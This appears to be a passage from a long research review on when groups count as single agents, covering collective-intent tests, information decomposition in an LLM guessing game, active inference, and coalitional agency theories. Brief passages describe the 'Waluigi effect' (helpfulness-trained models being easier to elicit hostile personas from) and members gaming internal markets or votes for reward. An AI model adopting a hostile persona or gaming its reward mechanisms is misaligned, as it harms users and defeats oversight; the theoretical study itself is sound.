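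The answer changes if both reason as "first movers", who choose as if the other player will adapt to their choice. Alice expects Bob to follow her to either café, so she goes to the good one, and Bob reasons the same way. The pair now behaves like the single agent. Both are wrong to expect the other to adapt, since neither can see the other's choice, but here the mistake does no harm. In chicken, first movers would each expect the other driver to swerve, so both would go straight and crash.

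Whether a group can be treated as one agent can reasonably depend on how its members reason, because this affects whether anyone can predict them as a unit. But rationality relations can describe many kinds of reasoning, including reasoning with limited abilities, so a modeller who chooses a relation after seeing what the group did can make the description fit much more easily.

The framework also describes only equilibria. AI systems that learn together sometimes cycle through strategies without settling, and the framework can't yet represent how such a group changes over time.

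### Collective intent in a single choice

The reviewer of Kulveit's essay who discussed matching pennies proposed a test that requires no interventions. A choice passes if some belief and utility function would make it the single best option. Each player's coin toss passes this test, but the pair's two tosses together fail it.

The pair has no opponent, so only its utilities for the four possible outcomes matter. Writing HT for its utility when Alice shows heads and Bob shows tails, and so on, the pair can expect:

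| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails | Bob tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice shows heads | HH | HT | average of HH and HT |
| Alice shows tails | TH | TT | average of TH and TT |
| Alice tosses | average of HH and TH | average of HT and TT | average of all four |

An average can't be higher than every number that goes into it, so the five combinations with a toss can tie for best but never be the single best. Only the four fixed combinations therefore show collective intent. If each combination is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the four outcomes, the ones that show intent are the corners of the shape that the points span.

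A constant utility function never passes this test, because it makes all the options tie. The test and the causal definition can also disagree in both directions. Two players who would show heads regardless of the payoffs have collective intent, because their choice is the single best one for a pair that values only the outcome where both show heads. But they can't be a non-trivial agent, because their policies never change. The equilibrium players of matching pennies have no collective intent, but they are a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function.

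The reviewer's test depends heavily on what the model includes outside the group. If the model contains only two night guards who each toss a coin to decide which door to watch, they show no collective intent. If it also includes a burglar who might predict any fixed arrangement, tossing coins could be their single best option. The more the outside world can vary, the easier it is to find a belief that justifies a given choice. The reviewer calls the model extremely simplistic, and a fuller version would need to limit which beliefs count.

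### Prediction and goals

A sensible utility function may predict a group's behaviour well even if the group doesn't have that goal in any stronger sense. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency. For example, a single-agent model might predict a country under VCG and a competitive market equally well. The country calculates the total utility that it maximises, but market prices can lead traders to the largest total gain without anyone calculating it.

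Interfering with the process that produces the behaviour could reveal the difference. A firm that wants profit will usually look for another supplier if its usual one closes. If one trader buys up all the others, the market will no longer produce the largest total gain, and it has no other way to seek it. An abstraction that leaves out such interventions can't distinguish these cases, just as the simple model of the robot left out tampering with the critic. A single-agent description is therefore better evidence of a goal if it keeps working under a wide range of interventions, including some on the group's own parts.

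The framework meets one of Kulveit's criteria, because a group and its members are the same type of mathematical object, and a modeller could combine several groups into a larger one. But Kulveit also wants to describe conflicts between levels, and goals one level has for another, such as a corporation's goal of making its employees more loyal. In the framework's simple model, the corporation takes its employees' place, which leaves no employees for it to influence.

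Before applying the test, a modeller also has to decide which members to treat as a group. Statistical methods, such as those based on Markov blankets (sets of variables that separate a system from its surroundings), may help find candidate groups.

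## Statistical signs that a group forms a whole

Researchers can use two statistical approaches to check records of members' behavior for signs that the group forms a whole. They use partial information decomposition to look for information that members carry only jointly, and methods based on Markov blankets to look for a boundary around the members.

### Information that only the pair carries

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Suppose two inputs are fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and the output is their "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one input is 1:

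| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only one of the two inputs still thinks the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each input alone carries 0 bits about the output. Together the inputs determine the output, so the pair carries 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

If the output copies the first input and ignores the second, the first input carries 1 bit of unique information about the output. If both inputs always show the same coin toss and the output copies it, the bit is redundant, because either input alone is enough to determine the output.

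Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition in 2010 to separate these forms. For two sources *X*₁ and *X*₂ and a target *Y*:

I(*X*₁; *Y*) = redundant + unique₁

I(*X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique₂

I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

Researchers can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but the right side has four unknowns, so they have to define one separately, usually redundancy. In the exclusive-or example, the definition makes no difference as long as no term is negative. Each input alone carries 0 bits, so the redundant and unique terms must all be 0.

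### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in AI teams playing a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents don't know each other's guesses or how many agents are playing. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

The game is hard for agents that think alike. If the target is 300 and ten agents each guess 25, the sum is 250. If each then adds 10, the sum rises to 350. They would succeed if five added 10 and five repeated their guess, but they have no way to agree on who should do which. Human groups reliably solve the game by developing specialised roles.

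Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with an occupation, a personality and values. In the third, agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do.

One measure took pairs of agents and estimated how much synergistic information their current guesses carried about their next guesses. Another concerned the group's error *V*, the sum of the guesses minus the target. It asked whether the current error predicted the next one better than the members' separate guesses *X*ₖ did:

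I(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ I(*X*ₖ now; *V* next)

Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the next error, and whether the third agent added anything to the best pair. Riedl used a separate statistical model to test whether agents differed consistently in how high they guessed or how they adjusted.

| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
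| Synergy above chance | yes | yes | yes |
| Three agents predict the next error | no | no | yes |
| Third agent adds to the best pair | slightly | no | no |
| Distinct roles | some | more | most |
| Success rate | similar | similar | similar |

The evidence for synergy in the whole-group measure was strongest in the plain condition (*p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest in the third (*p* = 0.02). The difference may be partly because the formula subtracts overlapping information once for every member who carries it, so its value falls when members align. Compared with shuffled data, only about 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups.

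The three conditions did not differ significantly in success. Across groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did (*p* = 0.014). Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs both a common aim and complementary contributions. A test of whether the third condition improved performance by increasing synergy narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053). Cause and effect are also hard to separate because synergy, redundancy and performance develop together during a game.

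Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into a "higher-order" collective. The GPT-4.1 results support a narrower conclusion, that the prompts changed how the groups organised themselves but did not make them measurably more successful. Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 did succeed more often with the added prompts. The much smaller Llama 8B mostly kept overshooting, and some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning about how to coordinate. The experiments do not test whether a team beats its best member, which Riedl did not set out to show. A single agent that controlled the whole sum could find the target by repeatedly halving the range.

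### A standard for claims of emergence

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want researchers to use this kind of analysis whenever they call a system more than the sum of its parts. They define a system's behaviour as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. A higher score isn't enough, because a person who copies an AI system's answers may do much better than before even though the information is unique to the AI.

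They apply the idea to a study in which people also improved on questions that the AI system could not answer alone. They count this improvement as synergy, and would do so even if the AI had only reminded people of something they already knew, because people's answers without the AI did not reveal that knowledge. The definition is precise, but it includes cases that many people would call a useful hint.

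Perfectly synchronised copies can't produce synergy, since they all carry the same information. Copies of one model may still produce it if their runs differ, as they did in the teams that beat their best member. Synergy also makes a group fragile. In the exclusive-or example, losing one input makes the other useless, whereas redundant information survives the loss of a member.

The full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources, so Riedl studied pairs and triplets of the ten agents. Analyzing only pairs can miss a great deal of information. For example, if an output depends on whether the number of heads in three coin tosses is odd, no pair of tosses carries any information about it, but all three together determine it.

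### The choice of redundancy function

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many proposed ways to complete the decomposition and finds no unique solution. Some of the properties researchers want in a measure are incompatible. Riedl and Rosas accept that no redundancy function is best for every purpose, and that the modeller also chooses the parts, the target and the timescale.

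Minimum mutual information, a common measure of redundancy, takes the smaller of the amounts of information that each source carries about the target on its own. Suppose the target is a record of two independent coin tosses, and the tosses are the sources. Each toss carries 1 bit about the record and together they carry 2, so the natural description is 1 unique bit each. Minimum mutual information instead gives 1 redundant bit, no unique information and 1 synergistic bit. Williams and Beer's original function gives the same result.

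This matters for Riedl's pair measure, whose target is the two agents' next guesses. If each agent guesses high or low at random in the first round and then repeats itself, the measure gives 1 bit of synergy even though the agents never influenced each other. One of Riedl's checks guards against this by shifting the agents' records in time, which keeps each agent's habits but breaks the alignment between agents. A real group must score higher than the shifted records.

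Riedl used Williams and Beer's function for the main analysis and minimum mutual information as a check, describing the latter as conservative about synergy because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But rearranging the three equations gives

synergistic = I(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) − I(*X*₁; *Y*) − I(*X*₂; *Y*) + redundant

so overestimating redundancy overestimates synergy by the same amount. The check was therefore more lenient than the main analysis and adds little support to it. The whole-group measure avoids the problem because it needs no redundancy function.

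### Agents behind Markov blankets

Active inference is a theory of agents that grew out of neuroscience, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo draws on it in his work on agents made of other agents. The theory starts from a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates a system's inside from its outside. Given the blanket's states, the inside and outside are statistically independent. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

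For example, a submarine's crew know the sea only through their instruments and affect it only through the engine, rudder and ballast tanks. Someone who already knew every instrument reading and control setting would learn nothing more about the sea from the crew's thoughts.

An agent in this theory predicts its observations and tries to keep them as predicted. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, explains this with a quantity called free energy:

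free energy = surprise + error in the agent's beliefs

Surprise is −log *P*(observations and actions), which is high when they are improbable. The second term measures how far the agent's beliefs about the outside are from those Bayes' rule would give. Perception reduces the second term, and action reduces future surprise. For example, someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can conclude that the heating is off, and can also put on a coat.

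The crew's members are agents with blankets of their own, made up of what each sees, hears, says and does. De Vries gives three conditions under which several such agents share an outer blanket and can count as one agent:

- The members influence each other only through what they do and perceive, and the outside world reaches the group only through its outward-facing senses and actions.
- Each member's own inference settles quickly compared with the pace at which members influence each other, so slow averages are enough to describe the group.
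- The group as a whole has a steady state, meaning that the probability of finding it in each condition stays the same over time.

A submarine crew on a long voyage might roughly meet all three conditions. An AI team that works for an hour and then shuts down may never reach a steady state, and one whose members talk on a public website may have no clear outer boundary.

Even when the conditions hold, the theory doesn't prove that the group has beliefs. De Vries notes that the equations of motion fully specify how the internal states change, and that interpreting those states as beliefs is an extra step. The states can also be interpreted in other ways.

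In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (2021), Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor objected that earlier simulations had built the collective into their agents or surroundings from the start. They simulated two agents looking for food on a ring of 60 cells. The agents shared one target, and each also had a private one. The pair did better when the agents could infer each other's beliefs and when their goals were aligned. This shows how members' abilities can help a group, but better performance alone doesn't make the pair an agent.

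### A group that infers but does not act

Some supporters of active inference hold that groups of such agents always form larger ones. Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, examined a case they could solve exactly. Each agent is either up or down and can see its neighbours. It assumes that they all reflect one hidden state, and calculates the probability that this state is up:

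*P*(up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(ζ + γΔ)))

Here Δ is the number of neighbours that are up minus the number that are down, γ is how much the agent trusts its neighbours, and ζ is its initial leaning. The agent goes up with that probability, which is 0.88 when γ = 0.5, the agent has no initial leaning and three of its four neighbours are up.

Physicists use the same rule to simulate a spin glass, a model of a magnet in which each atom tends to point the same way as some neighbours and the opposite way to others. In the long run, the system visits each arrangement with a probability that depends on its energy, which is lower when more of these tendencies are satisfied. If someone fixes the states of a few agents, the others' changing states become samples from the correct Bayesian probabilities given the fixed ones. The group therefore makes inferences about whole arrangements, although each member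 estimates only a single hidden state.

The equivalence is exact, but it holds only if agents move one at a time. Suppose two agents trust each other with γ = 2, so that each copies the other with probability 0.98. If they take turns, they agree 98 per cent of the time in the long run. If they move simultaneously, they agree only half the time, because a pair that disagrees usually swaps states and disagrees again.

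Trust must also be mutual and equal. If Alice tends to copy Bob while Bob tends to do the opposite of Alice, as in matching pennies, their choices cycle and no energy function of this kind describes them. The equivalence can also fail if agents assume a separate hidden state behind each neighbour. Few human groups or AI teams would satisfy all these requirements.

Even in the exact case, the group is not an active inference agent. Heins and colleagues describe it as passive because it infers but does not choose actions to control what it observes. They conclude that their result conflicts with the claim that systems consist of active inference agents at every level.

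### Flocks and schools

Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, used both statistical methods on a simulated flock. Each of 100 birds inferred its heading from its neighbours' headings. As the birds aligned, a blanket formed around part of the population, with some birds acting as its sensory states, some as its active states and others as its interior. The researchers then introduced a predator at random places, once before a large flock formed and once after. Birds that sensed it turned in random directions, and their alarm spread to their neighbours.

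Averaged over all pairs, the birds' states carried significant synergistic information about which quarter of the area the second predator was in, but not about where the first predator was. Unique and redundant information stayed close to zero. Maisto and colleagues call this implicit collective knowledge.

The explanation is probably simpler. Two neighbours in a flock normally point the same way, so a mismatch suggests that something has disturbed that part of it. One bird's heading is little evidence of a disturbance, because an undisturbed flock may fly in any direction. Mismatches also mean much less before the flock forms, because they are common then. An observer could therefore compare headings to help locate the predator, but the simulation doesn't show that the flock used this information. The flock broke up instead of escaping together.

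Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, has a better case, because the group's estimate is related to where the group goes. Heins simulated golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. Each simulated fish slows down in the dark and follows its neighbours, but none estimates which way the darkness increases. The difference in speed between two fish shows how darkness changes along the line between them, and comparing them with a third fish off that line shows how it changes in a second direction. Heins combined these differences into a probability distribution for the direction in which darkness increases fastest.

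For schools of 64 fish, the estimated direction was almost exactly right, with a cosine of 0.97 (1 is perfect). For schools of 256, the cosine fell to 0.54, partly because the correct direction varied across such a large school. Shuffling the speeds of nearby fish reduced the accuracy of the estimates to almost zero, so the estimates depended on which fish was swimming at which speed. The estimates were overconfident in larger schools. With 128 fish, squared errors in local estimates averaged about three times what their stated uncertainty implied.

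Heins also used the estimate and the school's previous direction to predict where it would swim next. The predictions worked best for small schools. A fitted line linking the predicted headings to success at finding darkness explained about 90 per cent of the variation between group sizes. This is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because there were only seven sizes and Heins had used the same evaluation data to select the model.

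Unlike the fair visitors' average guess, the fish's speed differences affect what the group does by physically helping to turn the school, much as a marching column turns towards its slower side. But Heins calculated the probability distribution from outside the school, and only hypothesises that the school's own movements carry out the inference. Testing this would require finding physical quantities in the school that change in the way the beliefs should.

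### Boundaries and synergy without a goal

Dennett's lectern has a surface that separates its inside from the room, and it stays in much the same condition for years, so a Markov blanket and a stable state are not enough for agency. De Vries's stricter version of the theory covers only systems that use energy to maintain themselves, which would exclude the lectern. But someone still has to decide to interpret the internal states as beliefs, and Dennett would ask what that interpretation helps to predict.

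Synergy doesn't require a common goal. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the exclusive or of the coins determines the winner. If Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin, neither coin alone carries any information about who wins, but together they carry 1 bit. By this measure the pair is perfectly synergistic, although its members are opponents. Riedl points out that such structure also arises in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought.

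A group with a shared goal can also show no synergy. If Alice and Bob always meet at the good café, their choices never vary, so their actions carry no information in this sense, and a perfectly reliable team like this would score zero.

Neither method identifies what a group wants. Riedl chose the group's error as the quantity to predict because the agents had instructions to reduce it, but the same formula would work if the quantity were whether their sum was odd or even. Active inference treats the states a system usually occupies as the ones it prefers, which is reasonable for body temperature but less so for a firm. The bakery chain that wanted to dominate its city lost money for three years, so an observer who inferred its goal from its usual state might conclude that it wanted to lose money. The causal test would instead be based on how the chain responded to changes.

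## Theories of agents made of other agents

Kulveit and Ngo want a theory in which agents consist of other agents from the outset, rather than one that looks for groups in a record of behaviour. The same mathematics would then describe a person, a firm and an alliance of firms.

### Three criteria

Kulveit compares the present with the time before game theory, when knowledge about cooperation and conflict lay scattered across military manuals, gambling theory and ethical treatises, and few people expected mathematics to unify it. He hopes for a similar unification covering states and citizens, firms and departments, and minds and their conflicting desires. The theory he wants would meet three criteria:

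- A group and its members are the same type of mathematical object, so that a group can itself be a member of something larger.
- The theory can describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and groups that gain agency at their members' expense.
- The objects are agents, with something that represents their beliefs and goals.

Voting theory partly meets the first criterion, since the voting rules Arrow studied turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. But members can also hold beliefs, bargain and vote tactically, while the group has only its ranking. Mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested agents to a desired result, falls further short, because the bidders at an auction are agents but the auction itself is a set of rules. Kulveit rejects any theory of this kind, which starts with agents and produces something like a contract instead of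 another agent.

In game theory, players have beliefs and goals, but a coalition is usually represented as a set of players and the payoffs they can obtain together. A modeller can treat the coalition as a single player in a larger game, but must then specify its goals by hand. Garrabrant proposed another formalism, Cartesian frames, which Kulveit finds better suited to modelling actions than beliefs and goals.

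Kulveit thinks active inference comes closest to a theory of agents made of other agents, because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs. In the versions closest to neuroscience, predictions and control also flow both up and down between levels. According to Ngo, however, the theory lacks conflict within the agent. An active inference agent can compete with other agents, but the theory does not model its goals as parties that bargain with or try to outwit each other. The theory therefore treats one level differently from the rest.

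Kulveit would eventually like to define what it means for a group to be kind to its members. Some people suppress parts of their minds, which he calls an internal dictatorship, while others look for arrangements in which parts with different desires can trust the whole. A good theory would state the difference exactly. It might also help with an AI system that has to serve a person whose wishes conflict.

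### From merging to bargaining

Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) sketches an approach that treats an agent's goals as "subagents" that protect their own interests. For example, suppose a medieval believer wants above all to get his soul into heaven, then learns that souls don't exist. He could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into a wish to avoid torture while alive. According to Ngo, the result depends on bargaining between the old goal and the believer's general wish to make his goals more systematic. A simple goal that gained influence early may keep it, as childhood goals do in many adults.

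Nothing outside the agent enforces such bargains. Ngo tentatively answers that someone who breaks his past self's promises has little reason to expect his future self to keep the ones he makes now.

In 2025 Ngo gave a fuller account, which runs as follows:

1. Several expected utility maximisers want to act as one agent. By Harsanyi's theorem, they should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, but such a sum cannot value fairness for its own sake, and members can gain by misreporting their utilities.
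2. They could instead agree on what to do in every possible situation, but they cannot foresee every situation.
3. They therefore agree on a procedure that will also work for decisions nobody has thought of. Each member might control one type of decision, for instance, or one member might choose who decides.
4. They will trust the procedure only if no member gains by gaming it.
5. They choose among such procedures by bargaining. Ngo suggests using existing theories, such as John Nash's, in which bargainers maximise the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement.

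This produces a group that can act, but a procedure has no obvious beliefs or goals, so it fails Kulveit's third criterion. Ngo starts again from active inference to supply those beliefs and goals.

### Bets, bids and votes

In active inference, a goal is a belief so rigid that the agent changes the world to fit it. Ngo counts any roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals as a member of the larger agent. The stricter the standard of consistency, the smaller the members, which can range from a whole ideology down to a few wishes about one object.

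The members of a composite agent will disagree, and the usual remedy is to average their views, giving more weight to confident members. This gives members a reason to exaggerate. If two members with equal weight think the probability of rain is 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 0.4, but the first can raise it to 0.6 by reporting a probability of 1. Ngo replaces averaging with three other mechanisms.

For beliefs, he proposes a prediction market. Members trade shares that pay 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Those who think rain is more likely than the price implies buy shares, which pushes the price up. Members who predict well grow richer and have more influence on later prices. Members can also specialise in what they know, and profit by correcting contradictions between prices.

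Choosing actions requires a different mechanism, because a plan works only if one member controls all of it. Ngo proposes an auction in which members bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. Suppose one member expects its plan to earn 9 and another expects its own to earn 6. The first can win with a bid of 7 and keep 2. If the second exaggerates its plan's value and bids 10, it wins but loses 4.

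The members also have to settle what counts as a reward. A market can't do this, because no later event reveals which values were correct. Ngo suggests a vote by random ballot, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose Alice wants a holiday in the mountains, Bob wants one by the sea, and neither values the other's choice. With equal votes, each has a 50% chance of a holiday worth 1. If both value a lake holiday at 0.7, they do better by both voting for that. Repeated bargains of this kind could build coalitions within coalitions. Ngo accepts the drawback that members have a reason to start from extreme positions so that others will offer them concessions to move.

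### The conjecture

Ngo conjectures that utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would, in many cases, end up with something like an active inference agent that uses markets, auctions and votes. The group's beliefs would then be its market prices, and its goals would be the results of its votes.

His main evidence is Critch's result that a Pareto-optimal machine shifts weight towards whichever owner predicted better. This resembles a bet, so it gives some support to the market but none to the auction or the vote. Auctions have separate support from a 2020 theorem by Michael Chang and colleagues. They proved that their market, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, has an equilibrium that produces the best possible policy. But the theorem assumes a given decision problem, so it doesn't cover members who disagree about what the rewards should be.

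A proof of the conjecture would need to define exactly who the bargainers are, what each gets without an agreement, and which procedures they can choose from. It would then have to show that the bargainers would choose this design over others that are equally hard to game. Ngo currently chooses each of the three mechanisms because it suits its task, and no deeper principle implies all three.

The mechanisms may also stop being hard to game once they are combined. In a toy version, Ngo lets members spend what they earn from predictions and rewards on bids and votes. One critic pointed out that a member controlling the agent's actions could create chaos that only it could predict, then bet on it. Another objected that a rich member could vote to reward some easy task and collect the reward forever. Ngo answered that other members would bid up the price of the task, and that extra spending on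 votes should have diminishing returns. He also accepted that the problem can't be ruled out, since something similar happens when people join cults.

### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, develop a simpler theory that has no markets, auctions or votes but does have proofs. In this theory, an agent is a probability distribution *P*ᵢ over outcomes, which represents both what it expects and what it tries to bring about. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability:

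*U*ᵢ(*o*) = log *P*ᵢ(*o*)

They choose this utility because developers train language models to give a high log probability to the text that actually comes next. Taking a weighted average of the members' utilities and converting it back into probabilities gives their logarithmic pool, *P*. The group is therefore a probability distribution, like each of its members.

A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own:

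Δᵢ = Σ *P*(*o*) log *P*ᵢ(*o*) − Σ *P*ᵢ(*o*) log *P*ᵢ(*o*) > 0

With only two outcomes, the members can't all gain. Suppose that Alice, choosing alone, would pick a Thai restaurant over an Indian one 60 per cent of the time, and Bob would do so 90 per cent of the time. With equal weights, the pair chooses Thai 79 per cent of the time. Thai has the higher utility for both, so Alice gains 0.08 because they go there more often than she would alone, and Bob loses 0.25 because they go less often than he would. Other weights give a different figure between 60 and 90 per cent, so Alice still gains and Bob still loses. If Alice and Bob had different favourites, both would lose, because each would get their favourite less often than they would alone.

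Linear pooling can't benefit everyone however many outcomes there are. Lee and colleagues explain that a linear pool works like a lottery that picks one member and follows that member's distribution. With two members, both would gain only if each preferred the other's distribution to their own. Before weighting, their two gains add up to

−Σ (*P*ₐ(*o*) − *P*ᵦ(*o*)) × (log *P*ₐ(*o*) − log *P*ᵦ(*o*))

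The larger probability also has the larger logarithm, so no product in the sum is negative. The total gain is therefore zero or less. This is awkward for Ngo's random ballot, a similar lottery, because its benefits would have to come from the bargains voters strike beforehand.

With three or more outcomes and logarithmic pooling, everyone can gain. In the construction that proves this, the members share a favourite outcome, and each has a different second choice that the others almost never choose. For two members, the numbers might be:

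| | Thai | Indian | Italian | Member's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | −0.33 |
| Bob alone | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | −0.33 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.051 | 0.051 | −0.56 each |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.20 each |

The logarithmic pool starts with √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01 for the Indian restaurant, the same for the Italian one, and 0.899 for the Thai one. Dividing by their total of 0.919 gives the last row. Each member gives the other's second choice a probability of only 0.001, so nearly all the pooled probability goes to the restaurant they both like best. Each gains 0.13. The proof extends to any number of members and any weights, as long as no member has all the weight and the second choices are unlikely enough.

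### Is the gain real?

Alice doesn't need Bob to get this gain. If she went to the Thai restaurant every time, her expected utility would be −0.11, better than she does in the pair. Lee and colleagues show that a member's gain can also be written as

Δᵢ = H(*P*ᵢ) − H(*P*) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*ᵢ)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how far the group's distribution is from the member's. KL is never negative, so a member can gain only if the group's distribution is less spread out than the member's. Under the theorem, a group can therefore benefit its members only by making their behaviour more predictable.

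That may not be what the members want. Alice presumably goes to the Indian restaurant one time in ten because she likes some variety. An agent that maximised expected utility plus entropy would follow exactly the rule that Lee and colleagues use to turn utilities into probabilities. By that standard, Alice's own distribution is the best one for her, so any group with a different distribution would make her worse off. Joining Bob, for example, lowers her score by 0.08.

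The measure has another problem if the distributions represent beliefs about things the group doesn't control. An earlier theorem in the same paper lets utilities differ from log probabilities, and its proof covers this case. Alice is 90 per cent sure of rain and wants sun, while Bob is 90 per cent sure of sun and wants rain. Pooling their beliefs gives rain and sun a probability of 0.5 each. The probability of the weather each person wants rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so both count as better off, although the weather hasn't changed. The expected gain is a real change in outcomes only if the group's distribution determines what happens, as when a language model draws its next word from it.

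The theory also takes the members' distributions as given, so it leaves out the strategic behaviour that led Ngo to markets and auctions, and it isn't a test of his conjecture. In the example with two restaurants, Bob could restore his 90 per cent by claiming he would choose Thai 98 per cent of the time.

### Members within members

The theory does better on relations between levels. A modeller can replace a member with several smaller members whose pooled distribution equals that member's. If they share its weight in the right proportions, the group's distribution doesn't change. However, the smaller members don't necessarily gain when the larger one does. A firm might gain by joining an alliance while one of its departments loses, which is the kind of situation in Kulveit's second criterion. Lee and colleagues also prove that some sets of members can't all gain, whatever their weights,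 and that splitting an agent into near-copies can't benefit all the copies.

But members are too easy to find. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different distributions, from two up. For instance, a fair coin is the equally weighted pool of a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time, but this does not show that the fair coin has two members. Lee and colleagues accept that the members in their theory need not correspond to any identifiable part of a trained model.

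Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after a video-game villain. Some users have reported that after developers train a language model to be helpful, it becomes easier to get it to play a hostile character. Suppose developers give more weight to a benevolent persona, "Luigi", but keep the model's overall distribution close to what it was. Changes in the weights of other personas must then cancel most of the effect, and Lee and colleagues prove that personas opposed to Luigi must gain weight unless others on Luigi's side lose it.

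This result depends on the limit on overall change. If developers let the model change as much as Luigi's extra weight implies, no other change has to offset that weight. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for the same small amount of overall change, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. They present both results as a theoretical baseline, so the results are not yet evidence about how any particular model works.

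### Does an agent need members?

Some critics doubt that agents need to have members, meaning other agents that they are made of. One argues that a single agent could choose which other agents to listen to and act as their coalition would want, without being built from them. Ngo compares this to saying that economists don't need companies because individuals could sign separate contracts with each other. The concept of a company is still useful, because one staff policy can replace hundreds of agreements and can cause disputes that can't be seen in any single contract. The critic replied that economists don't define individuals as companies either. That is a good reason not to make members part of the definition of an agent, but it doesn't settle how often a description with members works better.

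Another critic points out that chess programs, which search through possible moves and score positions by a fixed formula, pursue a goal without any members that bargain. Ngo answers that the division into members has to stop at agents with tasks as simple as picking up a cup. He also expects an agent with nearly unlimited foresight to behave much like the ideal single agent of standard theory. He thinks that before that point, members with different ways of seeing the world make an agent more robust. One member may be unable to fault a clever plan in its own terms but still recognise it as the kind of plan that fails.

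The same critic expects pressure for efficiency to turn members into mere parts. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms so specialised that people mistake it for a single jellyfish. Members of a coalition could also draw lots for a leader and obey the winner from then on, but Ngo thinks they would usually reject this because a compromise could leave all of them better off. Bargaining can disappear from a group, as the man o' war shows, but it may not do so in minds or firms, where conflicts often last for decades.

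The reviewer who proposed the test for collective intent thinks researchers should generally develop the theory of single agents first, though starting from groups might also help. If a group behaves like a single agent, a theory of single agents may be enough to describe it. Ngo's reason for not waiting is that standard theory gives agents fixed concepts and can't describe how they learn new ones. If an agent's learning depends on several members with different concepts, the theory of single agents can't be completed without describing those members.

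### One theory for every scale?

Ngo prefers "coalitional" to Kulveit's "hierarchical" because each layer of a hierarchy might work in a different way. He wants a scale-free theory, one that holds at every level. Biology offers some evidence against such a theory. Garrabrant has pointed out that a kidney looks less like an agent than a single cell does, although it lies between the cell and the whole person. A scale-free theory would have to explain why something at a middle level can be less like an agent than what is above and below it.

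Another objection is that agents' behaviour depends on facts specific to their scale. Ants in a colony cooperate mostly because they survive or die together, and a firm can plan ten years ahead only if no rival can bankrupt it sooner. Competition of this kind doesn't explain how millions of people cooperate in one country. The critic argues that a theory of that cooperation also has to describe how people extend their values to strangers, which ants don't do.

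A more radical objection is that agency isn't a single thing that a theory could describe. *Agency is not a natural kind* (SJ, 2026) compares agency to personal identity, which the philosopher Derek Parfit saw as a useful summary of other facts that breaks down in unusual cases. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) similarly treats features such as memory as ways of compressing a description, which modellers choose because they predict well in a particular context. On this view, a biologist and an economist may both be right to use different models of an agent.

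This doesn't rule out a common formalism, since Kulveit also counts something as an agent when it is useful to describe it as one. But it does set a fair test for a theory, which is whether what we learn at one scale can predict something new at another. The Waluigi theorem comes closest so far, by applying a result about pools of agents to the inside of one model, but it didn't predict anything new because people had reported the effect before anyone proved the theorem.

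## Which assumptions fail for groups of AI agents

Groups of AI agents can break four assumptions. Most of the models described so far were made with people in mind and rely on three of them: that a group has a fixed list of members, that the members are separate from each other, and that each member's preferences stay the same while the group works. Developers who test AI models one at a time often add the fourth, that well-behaved members make a well-behaved group.

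### Members that come and go

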